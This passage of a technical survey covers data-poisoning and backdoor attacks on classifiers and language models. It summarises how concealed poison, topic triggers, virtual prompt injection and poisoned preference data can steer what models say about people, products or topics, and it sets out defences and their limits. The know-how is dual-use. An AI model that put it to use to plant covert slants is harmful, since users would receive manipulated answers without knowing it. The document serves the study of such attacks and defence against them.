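and the collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with $g(x) = 0$. A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. Both are measures on new test inputs, so memorising the poisoned examples isn't enough.

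The attacker in these experiments didn't know the victim's training examples but had similar data. The researchers defined groups either by recorded attributes, such as age and race, or by having an algorithm sort the data into about 100 clusters. They then added examples from the targeted group, with a wrong label, to the training data.

The attack on CIFAR-10 added as many poisoned examples as the group had members, about 180 on average alongside 25,000 clean ones. In a network with all layers retrained, the error rate of the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points, while collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. IMDB film reviews were harder to attack: poisoning at the same ratio raised the error rate by 12.9 points, and doubling the ratio raised it by 30.3 points.

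In an income dataset, the trigger was a combination of recorded attributes. Poisoning lowered the model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%.

These figures describe the worst-hit groups, so the damage to a typical group would be smaller. The attack was also weaker when the attacker found the clusters with a different network from the victim's, causing about 16 points of damage on CIFAR-10 for the five worst-hit groups. Clusters also may not match any category that a person would recognise or care about, which makes them less useful to an attacker.

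Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't avoid the problem. Suppose a training set of $n$ examples comes from $k$ separate groups, and the learner labels each group using only that group's examples. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ examples, so an attacker can outnumber the correctly labeled ones by adding about that many with the wrong label. The more groups there are, the fewer examples the attacker needs. Real networks don't follow this model exactly, and even adding twice as many poisoned examples as a group contained never reduced its accuracy to zero.

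*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on many groups in the income data and still found that their vulnerability varied widely. Jagielski and colleagues had found that attacks generally did more damage to larger models, and *Fragile Giants* (2024) found the same on two of its three datasets.

### One chosen input

In the most extreme case, $g$ selects a single input, which doesn't need to contain a trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made image classifiers mislabel one unmodified test image. One of their examples was a face check at a staffed security desk, where the attacker can't alter the input.

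Their poisoned images also have correct labels. In the main experiment, the attacker slightly changes a photograph of a dog. People still label it a dog, but the network represents it much like a particular photograph of a fish. During training, the network adjusts its boundary between the classes to put the altered dog on the dog side. Because the fish's representation is close to the altered dog's, the network then classifies the fish as a dog too.

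The researchers repeated this with 1,099 different target images, adding one poisoned image for each, and succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. But the setting was unusually favourable to the attack because they retrained only the last layer of a network. That layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

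When all layers were retrained, a single poisoned image failed because the network learned to tell it apart from the target. With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. It succeeded more often on targets that were unusual for their class.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues later tested Poison Frogs and several other methods under different conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). In a version of the original setting, Poison Frogs succeeded 92% of the time. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim trained with random flips and crops of the images, which is standard practice. The rate was 7% when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for, and 1.33% when the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 under common test conditions.

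The mirror-image result matters most for ordinary inputs because an attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car doesn't know the exact photograph the camera will take. Text may be different, since two people can type exactly the same question, but these experiments covered only images.

Newer methods did better. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first to make correctly labelled poison work on deep networks trained from scratch. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch, and 32% on a second image collection. Two backdoor methods that used an inserted patch succeeded less than 3% of the time on either, so the lack of a trigger can't fully explain the low rates. All these methods were limited to correct labels and barely visible changes to the training images, which is much harder than adding wrong labels.

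Choosing related targets also helps the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew on sets of 30 target images. They succeeded on 13.4% of the targets when each set came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they picked the images at random from a class.

### Reach and precision

A trigger's reach is the share of ordinary inputs that contain it, meaning those with $g(x) = 1$. Its precision is the degree to which the planted behaviour is limited to those inputs.

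A trigger that appears in more ordinary inputs reaches more users but is also easier to discover, as with the film title. If a share $p$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a tester who tries $n$ random inputs will meet it at least once with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For a trigger in one of every 1,000 inputs, 1,000 tests give a 63% chance. For a trigger in one of every 100,000, the chance falls to 1%, but the attack also reaches a hundred times fewer users. A tester who meets the trigger may still miss the attack, since they would spot gibberish at once but might overlook a slightly warmer tone about a product.

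Clean training data can also overwrite a backdoor that has a common trigger. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and backdoors in the keyboard model faded sooner when their trigger sentences were common than when they were unusual. They hypothesize that other participants' data was more likely to contain inputs similar to the common triggers, paired with the correct answers.

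A rarer trigger avoids both problems but may look odd. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of text backdoors, recommends triggers that overlap little with clean data but also avoid rare words that a human inspector would notice, and these aims conflict. An attacker who targets a group of inputs faces a similar compromise. Jagielski and colleagues note that damage to a very large group may show up in overall accuracy, while damage to a very small one affects hardly anyone.

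An attack that activates on inputs without the trigger risks exposure, even when the trigger is rare. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words on three models, with success rates above 94% in every configuration. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, the false activation rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers.

Even a 0.3% rate of accidental activation can be high when few queries contain the trigger. If a model receives a million queries and 100 of them contain the trigger, a 94% success rate produces 94 intended activations, alongside about 3,000 accidental ones. Most people who saw the behaviour would never have used the trigger, and a developer could find the problem without knowing what the trigger was.

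Some trigger phrases barely restrict the planted behaviour to inputs that contain them. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate poisoned model for each of nine phrases. With phrases typical of formatted prompts, such as the heading of a multiple-choice question, the behaviour appeared in 94% to 95% of inputs with the trigger and 0% to 18% of those without it. With short medical phrases, it appeared in 28% to 29% of inputs without the trigger, almost as often as in a model poisoned with no trigger (32%). The study does not establish why.

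Planted behaviour is even harder to confine when the trigger is a concept. The models that recognised "Joe Biden" from other names for him generalised as the attacker wanted, but similar generalisation can spread the planted behaviour to other politicians.

### Near-trigger tests

Clean accuracy is a poor measure of precision, because most ordinary test inputs look nothing like the trigger. A better test uses inputs that almost contain it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, define near-trigger accuracy as the share of inputs with a similar but distinct trigger on which the model does not show the planted behaviour:

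$$\text{near-trigger accuracy} = 1 - \Pr\left[\text{planted behaviour} \mid \text{near-trigger}\right]$$

A score of 100% means no near-trigger set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the score stayed high whether they continued pretraining a model on poisoned text or fine-tuned one on poisoned examples. These experiments used a trigger that someone had to insert, so they don't show that a natural trigger would be as precise.

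The result also depends on which near-triggers the tester picks. *BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component in language models, reports success rates for several variants of one trigger. The exact trigger worked 96.60% of the time. The same tokens in reverse order worked 0.12% of the time (a near-trigger accuracy of 99.88%), while the first five tokens alone worked 79.75% of the time (a near-trigger accuracy of 20.25%). A tester who tried only the reversed version would wrongly conclude that the backdoor needs the exact trigger.

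When the trigger is a person's voice, the measured rate of false activations also depends on the test data. Krčo and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter model that takes audio directly. Other speakers' voices activated the attack in 3.8% of recordings from the collection that had supplied the target's voice. On another collection, the average was 26%, with large differences between training runs.

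A tester checking whether a natural trigger also affects closely related inputs has to decide which inputs those are. For a film title, they could include the sequel, other films with the same actor, and the same words used in another sense. For a person, they could include relatives, colleagues and rivals. An attack success rate doesn't measure how the model behaves on these inputs. For the models that disparage a famous person, Hughes and colleagues count negative answers only among those that discuss that person, so a model that had become just as negative about everyone else would get the same score.

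## The 2021 experiments on sentiment analysis, text generation and translation

Wallace and colleagues circulated their paper on concealed poisoning in 2020 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in June 2021. In their conclusion, they write that the attack, unlike adversarial examples, lets an adversary "control model predictions on benign user inputs". They tested it on a classifier that labels film reviews, a model that writes text, and a model that translates German into English. They also wanted the poisoned examples to be hard for a developer to find, which was not a goal for Jagielski and colleagues in their work on subpopulation attacks from the same year.

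### An outer goal and an inner training run

The attack has the two levels described earlier. The outer level is the attacker's goal of making the model give a chosen output for every input that contains the trigger phrase, and the inner level is the developer's ordinary training.

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the review classifier output the label "positive", the text generator produce a negative remark about a product, and the translator put a particular wrong phrase in the English sentence. In all three cases, they picked the poisoned examples with a search guided by gradients, which measure how small changes in one quantity affect another.

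### Overt and concealed poison

The obvious way to poison a classifier's predictions about a film is to add training sentences that contain the film's title and carry the wrong label. Wallace and colleagues call these "with-overlap" examples, and they are called overt poison here. They work very well but are easy to find once a developer suspects a problem. If the developer notices that the classifier labels everything written about one film as positive, a search of the training data for the title takes seconds and finds every poisoned example. The developer can then end the attack by deleting those examples and retraining.

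Concealed poison ("no-overlap" in the paper) has to meet an extra condition. Write $W(x)$ for the set of words in an example $x$, and $\tau$ for the trigger phrase. Then

$$W(x) \cap W(\tau) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{\text{poison}}$$

No poisoned example shares a word with the trigger, so the same keyword search now finds none of them. It may still find unpoisoned sentences about the film, which could persuade the developer that the data isn't causing the problem.

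A model can learn something about a phrase from sentences that don't contain it, because a neural network uses most of its parameters for all the text it processes. Training on an example about one subject therefore shifts the model's predictions about other subjects a little, and an attacker can look for examples whose shifts add up to the prediction they want for the phrase.

How this happens inside the network is less clear. One possible explanation was the mechanism behind Poison Frogs, the image attack in which an altered dog photo has nearly the same internal representation as a particular fish photo. To check, Wallace and colleagues plotted the classifier's internal representations of 700 ordinary training sentences, 10 concealed examples and 20 test sentences containing the trigger. In an unpoisoned model, many of the concealed examples were farther from the test sentences than ordinary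 training sentences were, so closeness can't be the whole explanation. In the poisoned model, some of the concealed examples were close to the test sentences, and some of the test sentences had moved to the positive side. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the plot covers only one trigger phrase and flattens a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

### Film reviews

The trigger in the main experiment was the full title "James Bond: No Time to Die". With 50 overt examples in the training set, the classifier labelled 100% of the negative test sentences containing the title as positive. With 50 concealed examples, it labelled 49% of those sentences as positive, and clean accuracy barely changed.

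The sample was small, at 100 test sentences. If these were drawn at random from all the negative sentences someone might write about the film, a 49% result would be compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 59%. That range doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Wallace and colleagues give the size of the training set as 67,439 examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), who reused the set-up to test a defence in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, count 67,349, so the original paper probably swapped two digits. The difference is unimportant. It matters more that most of the examples are fragments, since the Treebank labels the phrases inside each sentence as well as the sentence itself. Without the fragments, only 6,970 examples remain, including the poisoned ones. Fifty poisoned examples are 0.07% of the full set but about 0.7%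 of the whole sentences.

The choice of title probably helped the attack too. The film came out in September 2021, and the Treebank dates from 2013, so the clean data contained no sentences about the film that could have counteracted the poisoned examples. The attack might have been harder with a phrase that was common in the clean data, as the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues with common and rare triggers suggest.

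### What a 49% success rate does to an opinion survey

A poisoning attack that succeeds 49% of the time would cause a serious error for a company that uses the classifier to measure opinion.

If 600 of 1,000 posts about the film are negative and 400 are positive, the true approval rate is 40%. If the poisoned classifier labels 49% of the negative posts as positive, it adds 294 posts to the positive count. The company then counts 694 positive posts and reports an approval rate of 69.4%.

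The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every post contains the full trigger phrase.
- The classifier makes no other mistakes, and the poison leaves positive posts alone.
- Real posts flip as often as the test sentences did.

The assumption about other mistakes has little effect on the result. If the classifier got 5.2% of posts wrong, as its clean accuracy of 94.8% implies, and made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of post, an unpoisoned survey would show 41% approval instead of 40%.

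The assumption about the phrase matters a lot more. Few people type "James Bond: No Time to Die" in full when "the new Bond" will do. Let $a$ be the true approval rate, $s$ the attack success rate and $c$ the share of negative posts that contain the trigger. The measured approval rate is then

$$a' = a + c\,s\,(1 - a)$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $s = 0.49$, the result is 69.4% if every post uses the full title. It falls to 54.7% if only half of the negative posts use it, and to about 43% if only a tenth do. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker whose product has a short, distinctive name.

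Overt poison also has a drawback. With $s = 1$ and $c = 1$, the formula gives a measured approval of 100%. No film gets that, so anyone reading the report would suspect the classifier. A figure of 69.4% looks like an ordinary good result, so the weaker attack might serve the attacker better for this purpose.

### Generated text about the iPhone

For the second task, Wallace and colleagues took a language model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on about 50,000 Reddit comments to write the next comment in a thread. The trigger was "Apple iPhone", and the attacker wanted the model to write negative sentences about the phone. The researchers generated 100 samples from each poisoned model, and people judged which were negative.

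This was harder than flipping a label. Even with overt poison, the model began to write negative sentences only after training on at least 50 poisoned examples. With 150 concealed examples, a poison rate of about 0.3%, nearly 20% of the samples were negative. The researchers also tested an unpoisoned model, which is a useful comparison because a model trained on Reddit comments may write negative sentences about a phone even without poisoning.

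One likely reason for the weaker effect is that a text generator makes a new choice at every token and has many ways to continue a sentence about a phone without judging it. In a classifier, the poison only has to change a single choice between two labels. A 20% rate may still be enough for an attacker, since a text generator's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway, and a user who gets one negative remark about a product has little reason to suspect tampering.

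### Iced coffee into hot coffee

Wallace and colleagues expected translation to be the hardest of the three tasks and included it to find the limits of the attack. They thought the link between input and output would be hard to break because a sentence has very few correct translations. The link is looser in a review classifier, where many different sentences share one label.

The researchers trained a German-to-English model on 160,239 sentence pairs. In one attack, they tried to make the model translate the German word for iced coffee as "hot coffee". In another, they tried to make it translate beef burger as "fish burger". They wrote 36 varied German inputs containing the trigger and checked the translations by hand. Only the exact phrase counted as a success, so "a hot cup of coffee" would have been a failure.

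For the coffee attack, overt poison succeeded 100% of the time once the training data contained more than 30 poisoned examples (about 0.02% of the data). Concealed poison began to work only above 50 examples and succeeded just over 40% of the time with 150.

The concealed result has two qualifications. First, the researchers relaxed the rule on overlap by allowing the poisoned examples to contain "coffee" or "burger", but not "iced", "hot", "beef" or "fish". A developer who searched the data for "coffee" could therefore have found some of them among the legitimate sentences about coffee. Second, the 150 examples were repeats of a set of 50. Many developers remove duplicates before training, which here would have left only 50 poisoned examples, the number at which the attack was just starting to work.

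| Task | Clean training data | Overt poison | Concealed poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | 67,439 examples | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| **Text about the iPhone** | About 50,000 comments | Starts to work at 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 examples |
| **Translation of "iced coffee"** | 160,239 sentence pairs | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples, under the relaxed rule |

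The percentages in different rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tasks. The gap between overt and concealed poison is easier to interpret. On translation, the attacker needed about five times as many concealed examples as overt ones to get less than half the effect.

Wallace and colleagues explain that they deliberately kept all these failures harmless, choosing mistakes such as classifying text about James Bond as positive instead of exposing a weakness in a real product.

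### Three defences

The same paper tests three ways to limit the damage, all on the film-review classifier. They differ in how much the defender has to know.

**Stopping training early** requires no knowledge of the attack. Developers usually train until accuracy on held-out data stops rising. In these experiments, that accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the overt attack climbed slowly. A developer who stops sooner than usual therefore gets a model that has learned most of the task and less of the poison. Wallace and colleagues call this a moderate defence that lowers accuracy somewhat. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports the same pattern in later experiments, for poisoned examples with either wrong or correct labels.

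A defender who stops training early can measure the accuracy they lose. But if they don't know the trigger, they can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tell whether they stopped early enough.

**Ranking by perplexity** uses the fact that concealed examples often contain phrases that aren't fluent English. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

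$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p\left(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}\right)\right)$$

so a text full of unlikely words gets a high score. The researchers scored the 6,970 whole sentences with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and ranked them from the strangest to the most ordinary. An inspector who read the top 622, about 9% of the data, would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned examples.

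Reading 622 sentences at random would turn up four or five poisoned examples, so the ranking is about four times better than chance. It still misses almost two thirds of the poisoned examples, partly because genuine film reviews also contain strange sentences. One in the data reads "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites", to which a language model assigns a low probability.

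**Ranking by embedding distance** requires a defender who already knows the trigger phrase. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text. The defender collects test sentences that contain the trigger and that the model got wrong, then ranks the training examples by how close their embeddings are to that of the nearest such sentence. This relies on the finding that some concealed examples end up near the triggered sentences after training. An inspector had to read 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data, to find 42 of the 50 poisoned examples.

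That is also about four times better than chance. Inspecting the sentences is feasible for a dataset of this size, since at ten seconds each it would take a little over four hours. If the same proportion held for a million examples, the inspector would have to read 223,000. Deleting the top of the list unread would be quicker, but it would discard 1,513 clean sentences along with the 42 poisoned ones.

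The counts also assume that the inspector recognises a poisoned example on sight. They measure how many poisoned examples the inspector finds, but not how well the attack would work afterwards with the eight still in the data.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, argue that methods of this kind unrealistically assume the defender knows the style of the attack. The objection applies most strongly to embedding distance, which is useless without the trigger phrase. It applies less to perplexity, where the defender only has to suspect that the poisoned examples read badly, and not at all to early stopping.

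Xu and colleagues instead change the training itself, capping how far any one example can move the parameters and adding random noise. In their best cases, this nearly eliminated the attack. For one model that sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, the attack's success rate fell from 94.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. But they tested the defence only on poison that contained the trigger. They argue that such examples differ sharply from what the model predicts and so cause unusually large changes to its parameters. It remains an open question whether concealed examples, which they did not test, do the same.

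Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a defence on concealed poison, with much better results than either ranking. They start from a suspicious prediction, estimate how much each training example contributed to it, remove the examples with abnormally large contributions, and retrain until the prediction changes. On average this removed 99.6% of the poisoned examples and 0.02% of the clean ones, and accuracy rose slightly. However, the attack in their test was narrower, targeting one chosen review at a time from a list of eight rather than every sentence containing a phrase. The defence also needs a suspicious prediction to start from. Their method for finding one among many test inputs worked almost perfectly on this attack, but only when the target was among the inputs examined.

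Wallace and colleagues put more weight on knowing where training data comes from. They question the standard practice of taking text from untrusted public sources and argue for putting data quality ahead of quantity. Records of where the data came from would especially help with concealed poison, because a developer who can't recognise the bad examples by their words might still trace them to a common source.

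### How far the results reach

The attack had favourable conditions. The researchers knew the victim's type of model and something about its data, which a real attacker might not. They tried only a few trigger phrases (four for sentiment, three of which were used to test the ranking defences). They built the sentiment test sentences from templates, so the sentences varied less than real posts do. These figures are not enough to tell whether a sarcastic post, or a long one that mentions the film once in passing, would be easier or harder to flip.

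The models were small by today's standards. The review classifier has 125 million parameters, and current language models have thousands of times as many. For classification, *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) later re-ran the concealed attack with 50 poisoned examples on 20 phrase-model pairs, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 39% to 87%, or from 5% to 57% after the training data was filtered. The 14-billion-parameter models fell in the middle of the range, so size alone offered no obvious protection.

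Xue and colleagues found a success rate of 73% for "James Bond" on RoBERTa Base, the trigger and model closest to the original experiment, compared with 49% in the original. Their trigger was shorter and their test sentences were different, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they make it unlikely that the 2021 result was a fluke of one phrase or one training run.

All 20 of those models only chose labels. The result on generated text is still based on one small model and 100 samples per test. The evidence on whether a phrase can change what a large model writes comes from later work on chat models.

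## Steering what chat models say about a person, product or topic

A poisoned chat model can give a slanted answer that contains no error, because a question such as "what do you think of this company?" has many acceptable answers, some warmer than others. Nobody can tell from that answer alone that someone poisoned the model. In sentiment classification, by contrast, a film review has a correct label, so a classifier that calls a scathing review positive has made a mistake.

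*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) expresses this with a second test, written $t^{*}$ here, which returns 1 if an output $y$ has the slant the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. In classification, only one label is right, so the attacker's label must be wrong whenever it differs from a clean model's. But a summary or chat answer can be accurate and still pass the attacker's test.

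Success is then a change in a rate, measured on prompts that contain the trigger:

$$\text{steering effect} = \Pr\left[t^{*}(y) = 1 \mid \text{poisoned model}\right] - \Pr\left[t^{*}(y) = 1 \mid \text{clean model}\right]$$

Both models answer the same prompts. The slant can be a tone, a mention or recommendation of a brand, or a false statement of fact.

The subtraction is necessary because clean models have their own leanings. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned a chat model against Joe Biden, then asked it about Donald Trump. It was negative about Trump in 36.0% of its answers, but the clean model was negative about him in 35.5%, so almost none of that negativity came from the poisoning.

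### Summaries with a chosen slant

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2021 experiments are now dated. Their main model had 140 million parameters and summarised BBC news articles. The attacker wanted it to write a positive summary of any article containing the trigger word "Bolshevik". The attack had to work on articles written by other people.

When the attacker controlled the training, the altered model wrote positive summaries for 65.3% of test articles with the trigger and 40.3% without it. The original model did so for 41.2% of the articles with the trigger. Summary quality fell only slightly, from 41.7 to 40.2 on a standard score that counts words shared with a human-written summary.

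Poisoned data alone had about half the effect, raising the share to 53.7%. Even that required 79,960 poisoned summaries alongside 204,045 clean ones, a poison rate of 28%, which few attackers could expect to achieve.

The scores should be treated with some caution, because the same kind of sentiment classifier guided the attack and judged the results. One of the paper's examples of a positive summary begins "A badass lion has escaped", which doesn't promote anyone. The summaries of some articles also stayed negative whatever the attacker did, because no coherent summary of those articles could be positive.

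Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that doesn't require knowing the slant. The defender inserts candidate names into a set of test articles, one name at a time, and measures how much each name changes the model's outputs. A name that changes them far more than the others is probably a trigger. In a test with 40 company names, the method correctly picked out "Twitter". It also gave a high score to "Facebook", probably because the model represents the two names similarly. The method finds only triggers on the defender's list, and each extra name requires another run through the whole test set.

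### One phrase across many tasks

Instruction tuning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction. It is supposed to make the model good at tasks it has never seen. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* examines whether planted behaviour also spreads to unseen tasks.

The researchers trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, with about 500 examples from each. They tested the models on thirteen other classification tasks, using negative texts with "James Bond" inserted. When the training data included 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels (about 2% of the data), the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. The tasks included detecting hate speech and threats, so a moderation system built on such a model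 could let a threat through because it mentioned James Bond.

Poisoned examples with correct labels were less effective but still worked. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400. The attack even worked on the phrase "this talentless actor", which the models learned to associate with positive text.

A second experiment tested whether poisoning could make the model fail at every task, including translation and summarising, whenever the phrase appeared. The poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Inserting a name into a text can make the reference answer wrong, and the insertion alone lowered the unpoisoned model's score by 8.1 points. The more effective version of the attack lowered scores by 39.3 points on average. This is closer to sabotage than to steering, because users would notice two-character answers at once.

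The researchers tried two kinds of defence on the classification attack:

- **Filtering by loss.** They briefly trained a model, removed the 6.3% of examples that it predicted worst, and retrained. This removed half the poison and cut the error rate to 35.2%, at a cost of 3 points of ordinary accuracy. The timing was delicate. With a model trained for six passes over the data instead of two, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove the same amount of poison.
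- **Training less.** Stopping after two passes instead of ten cut the error rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and cost 4.5 points of accuracy. Training in smaller steps cut it to 29.9% and cost 8 points.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the classification attack on three newer models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 poisoned examples. The models misclassified 89% to 99% of the texts containing "James Bond". They also misclassified about 20% of texts containing "Tom Jerry", a control name that had not been poisoned, so the poison accounts for roughly 70 to 78 percentage points of the error rate. In one model, "James" alone worked as a trigger about 43% of the time, so the attack would also have affected texts about other people called James.

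### A topic as the trigger

These experiments still mostly changed labels. Yan and colleagues went on to open-ended answers, and made the trigger a topic instead of a phrase. They wanted the model to behave as if someone had added an instruction to the user's request:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

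Here $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of all requests about the topic, $p$ is the attacker's instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and $x \oplus p$ is a request $x$ joined with $p$. The researchers call $p$ a virtual prompt because, unlike the text in a prompt injection, it never appears in the input.

The researchers attacked Alpaca, an early open chat model trained on 52,000 instructions and answers. They replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with poisoned ones. They then gave the model 200 new prompts about each topic and used ChatGPT to classify each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. The table shows the share of negative answers from the 7-billion-parameter version.

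| Topic | Original model | Trained on ordinary answers about the topic | Openly told to be negative | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe Biden** | 0% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| **OpenAI** | 6.0% | 4.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| **Abortion** | 10.0% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The second column is for a model trained on the same extra prompts as the poisoned one, but with ordinary answers. It shows that training on more prompts about Biden does not by itself make a model's answers about him more negative. More surprisingly, the third column shows that poisoning changed the answers more than asking the original model to be negative did. The poisoned examples showed Alpaca directly what to write, whereas asking relied on its ability to follow instructions, which wasn't very good.

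The attack also worked with much less poisoned data. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples the figure was 26%. Poisoning more than 1% of the data had little further effect, probably because some prompts, such as one asking which president Biden had served under as vice president, leave no room for an opinion.

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to shift because people have written so much about it, while OpenAI was still fairly new when the model's pretraining data was collected. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately. The original model was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, which left less room for positive steering, and poisoning raised the share to 93.0%. For abortion, the positive share rose from 35.5% to 73.0%.

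The poisoning made answers worse only on the target topic. GPT-4 rated the original model's answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 and the negatively poisoned model's 5.3, while ratings for general prompts hardly changed. The researchers found the bias hard to spot without checking the answers against other sources.

### What the defences left behind

The most effective defence that Yan and colleagues tried was to have ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example and discard those with low ratings. This reduced negative steering on Biden and OpenAI to about the level of a clean model. It worked less well against steering on abortion and positive steering on Biden.

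The details of this result are less reassuring, starting with the filter's removal of more than 80% of the training data. About 3 of the 520 poisoned examples survived in the attack that made the model negative about OpenAI, but about 106 survived in the attack that flattered Biden. In the Biden attack, the filter removed a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, so the poison rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. Flattering answers may have few of the flaws that the filter is designed to detect.

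Another defense was to add ordinary answers about the topic to the training data. At a poison rate of 0.5%, adding two ordinary answers for every poisoned one cut negative answers about Biden from 44.5% to 13.0%. But the defender has to guess which topic the attacker chose, and can't cover every person and product.

Asking the model to avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. It helped more with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model that the researchers poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The request cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still above the 0.5% from a clean model.

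### Planted mentions in newer models

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on more recent models in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark covering 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The trigger was the kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the attack succeeded if the answer mentioned a year, animal, place or name that the attacker had chosen.

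Across 16 versions of the attack on the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%. Counting only the version that worked best against each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. These are the attacker's best cases, selected after all the results were known. The average success rates on the two story-writing tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. The planted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard ability tests changed by about one point.

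A model can mention something without expressing an opinion about it, as when a poem names Guatemala without praising it. An unpoisoned poem will also sometimes contain an animal, so these mention rates need a clean comparison as much as sentiment does. Sun and colleagues did check for mentions on the unrelated tasks before fine-tuning and found none. The results are still relevant to advertising, where an attacker may only want the model to name a brand.

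Long answers were harder to poison. In one version of the attack, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. The training method mattered even more. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters.

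However, full fine-tuning may not be a reliable defence. Yan and colleagues found that the attack worked better with full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, where 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative, compared with 33.0% with LoRA. The two studies used different tasks, amounts of data and training settings, and neither isolates the reason. PoisonForge notes which training choices weakened the attack but doesn't otherwise evaluate defences.

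### Poisoned preferences

Attackers can also poison the preference comparisons used in post-training. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed early on that poisoned comparisons could make a model promote or disparage a chosen target. They tested six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, each with positive and negative sentiment on two public datasets. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset and nearly 5% of the other.

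A reward model, which learns from such pairs to score answers, passed the bias on to the main model. In each round, the main model generated 32 answers to every prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest, so a small bias in the scores grew from round to round. On the smaller dataset, the clean reward model scored a planted answer above the original preferred one 22.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the poisoned reward models.

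The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases, meaning that the share of wanted answers kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of answers ended up mentioning the name favourably, while in five of the negative cases the share of wanted answers never rose above about 3%.

The attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues had no trigger to limit when it took effect, and they acknowledge that it could be over-aggressive. A model that mentioned Coca Cola in almost every answer would not stay in use for long. As a defense, they suggest taking the reward model's data from a different source than the main model's. A clean reward model rarely picked planted answers until those answers made up most of the main model's output.

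### Ratings from a single user

Many chat services let users rate answers, and some developers train on the ratings. All users share the updated model, so one person's ratings can in principle change the answers everyone else gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this using simulated feedback and models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but couldn't write the answers.

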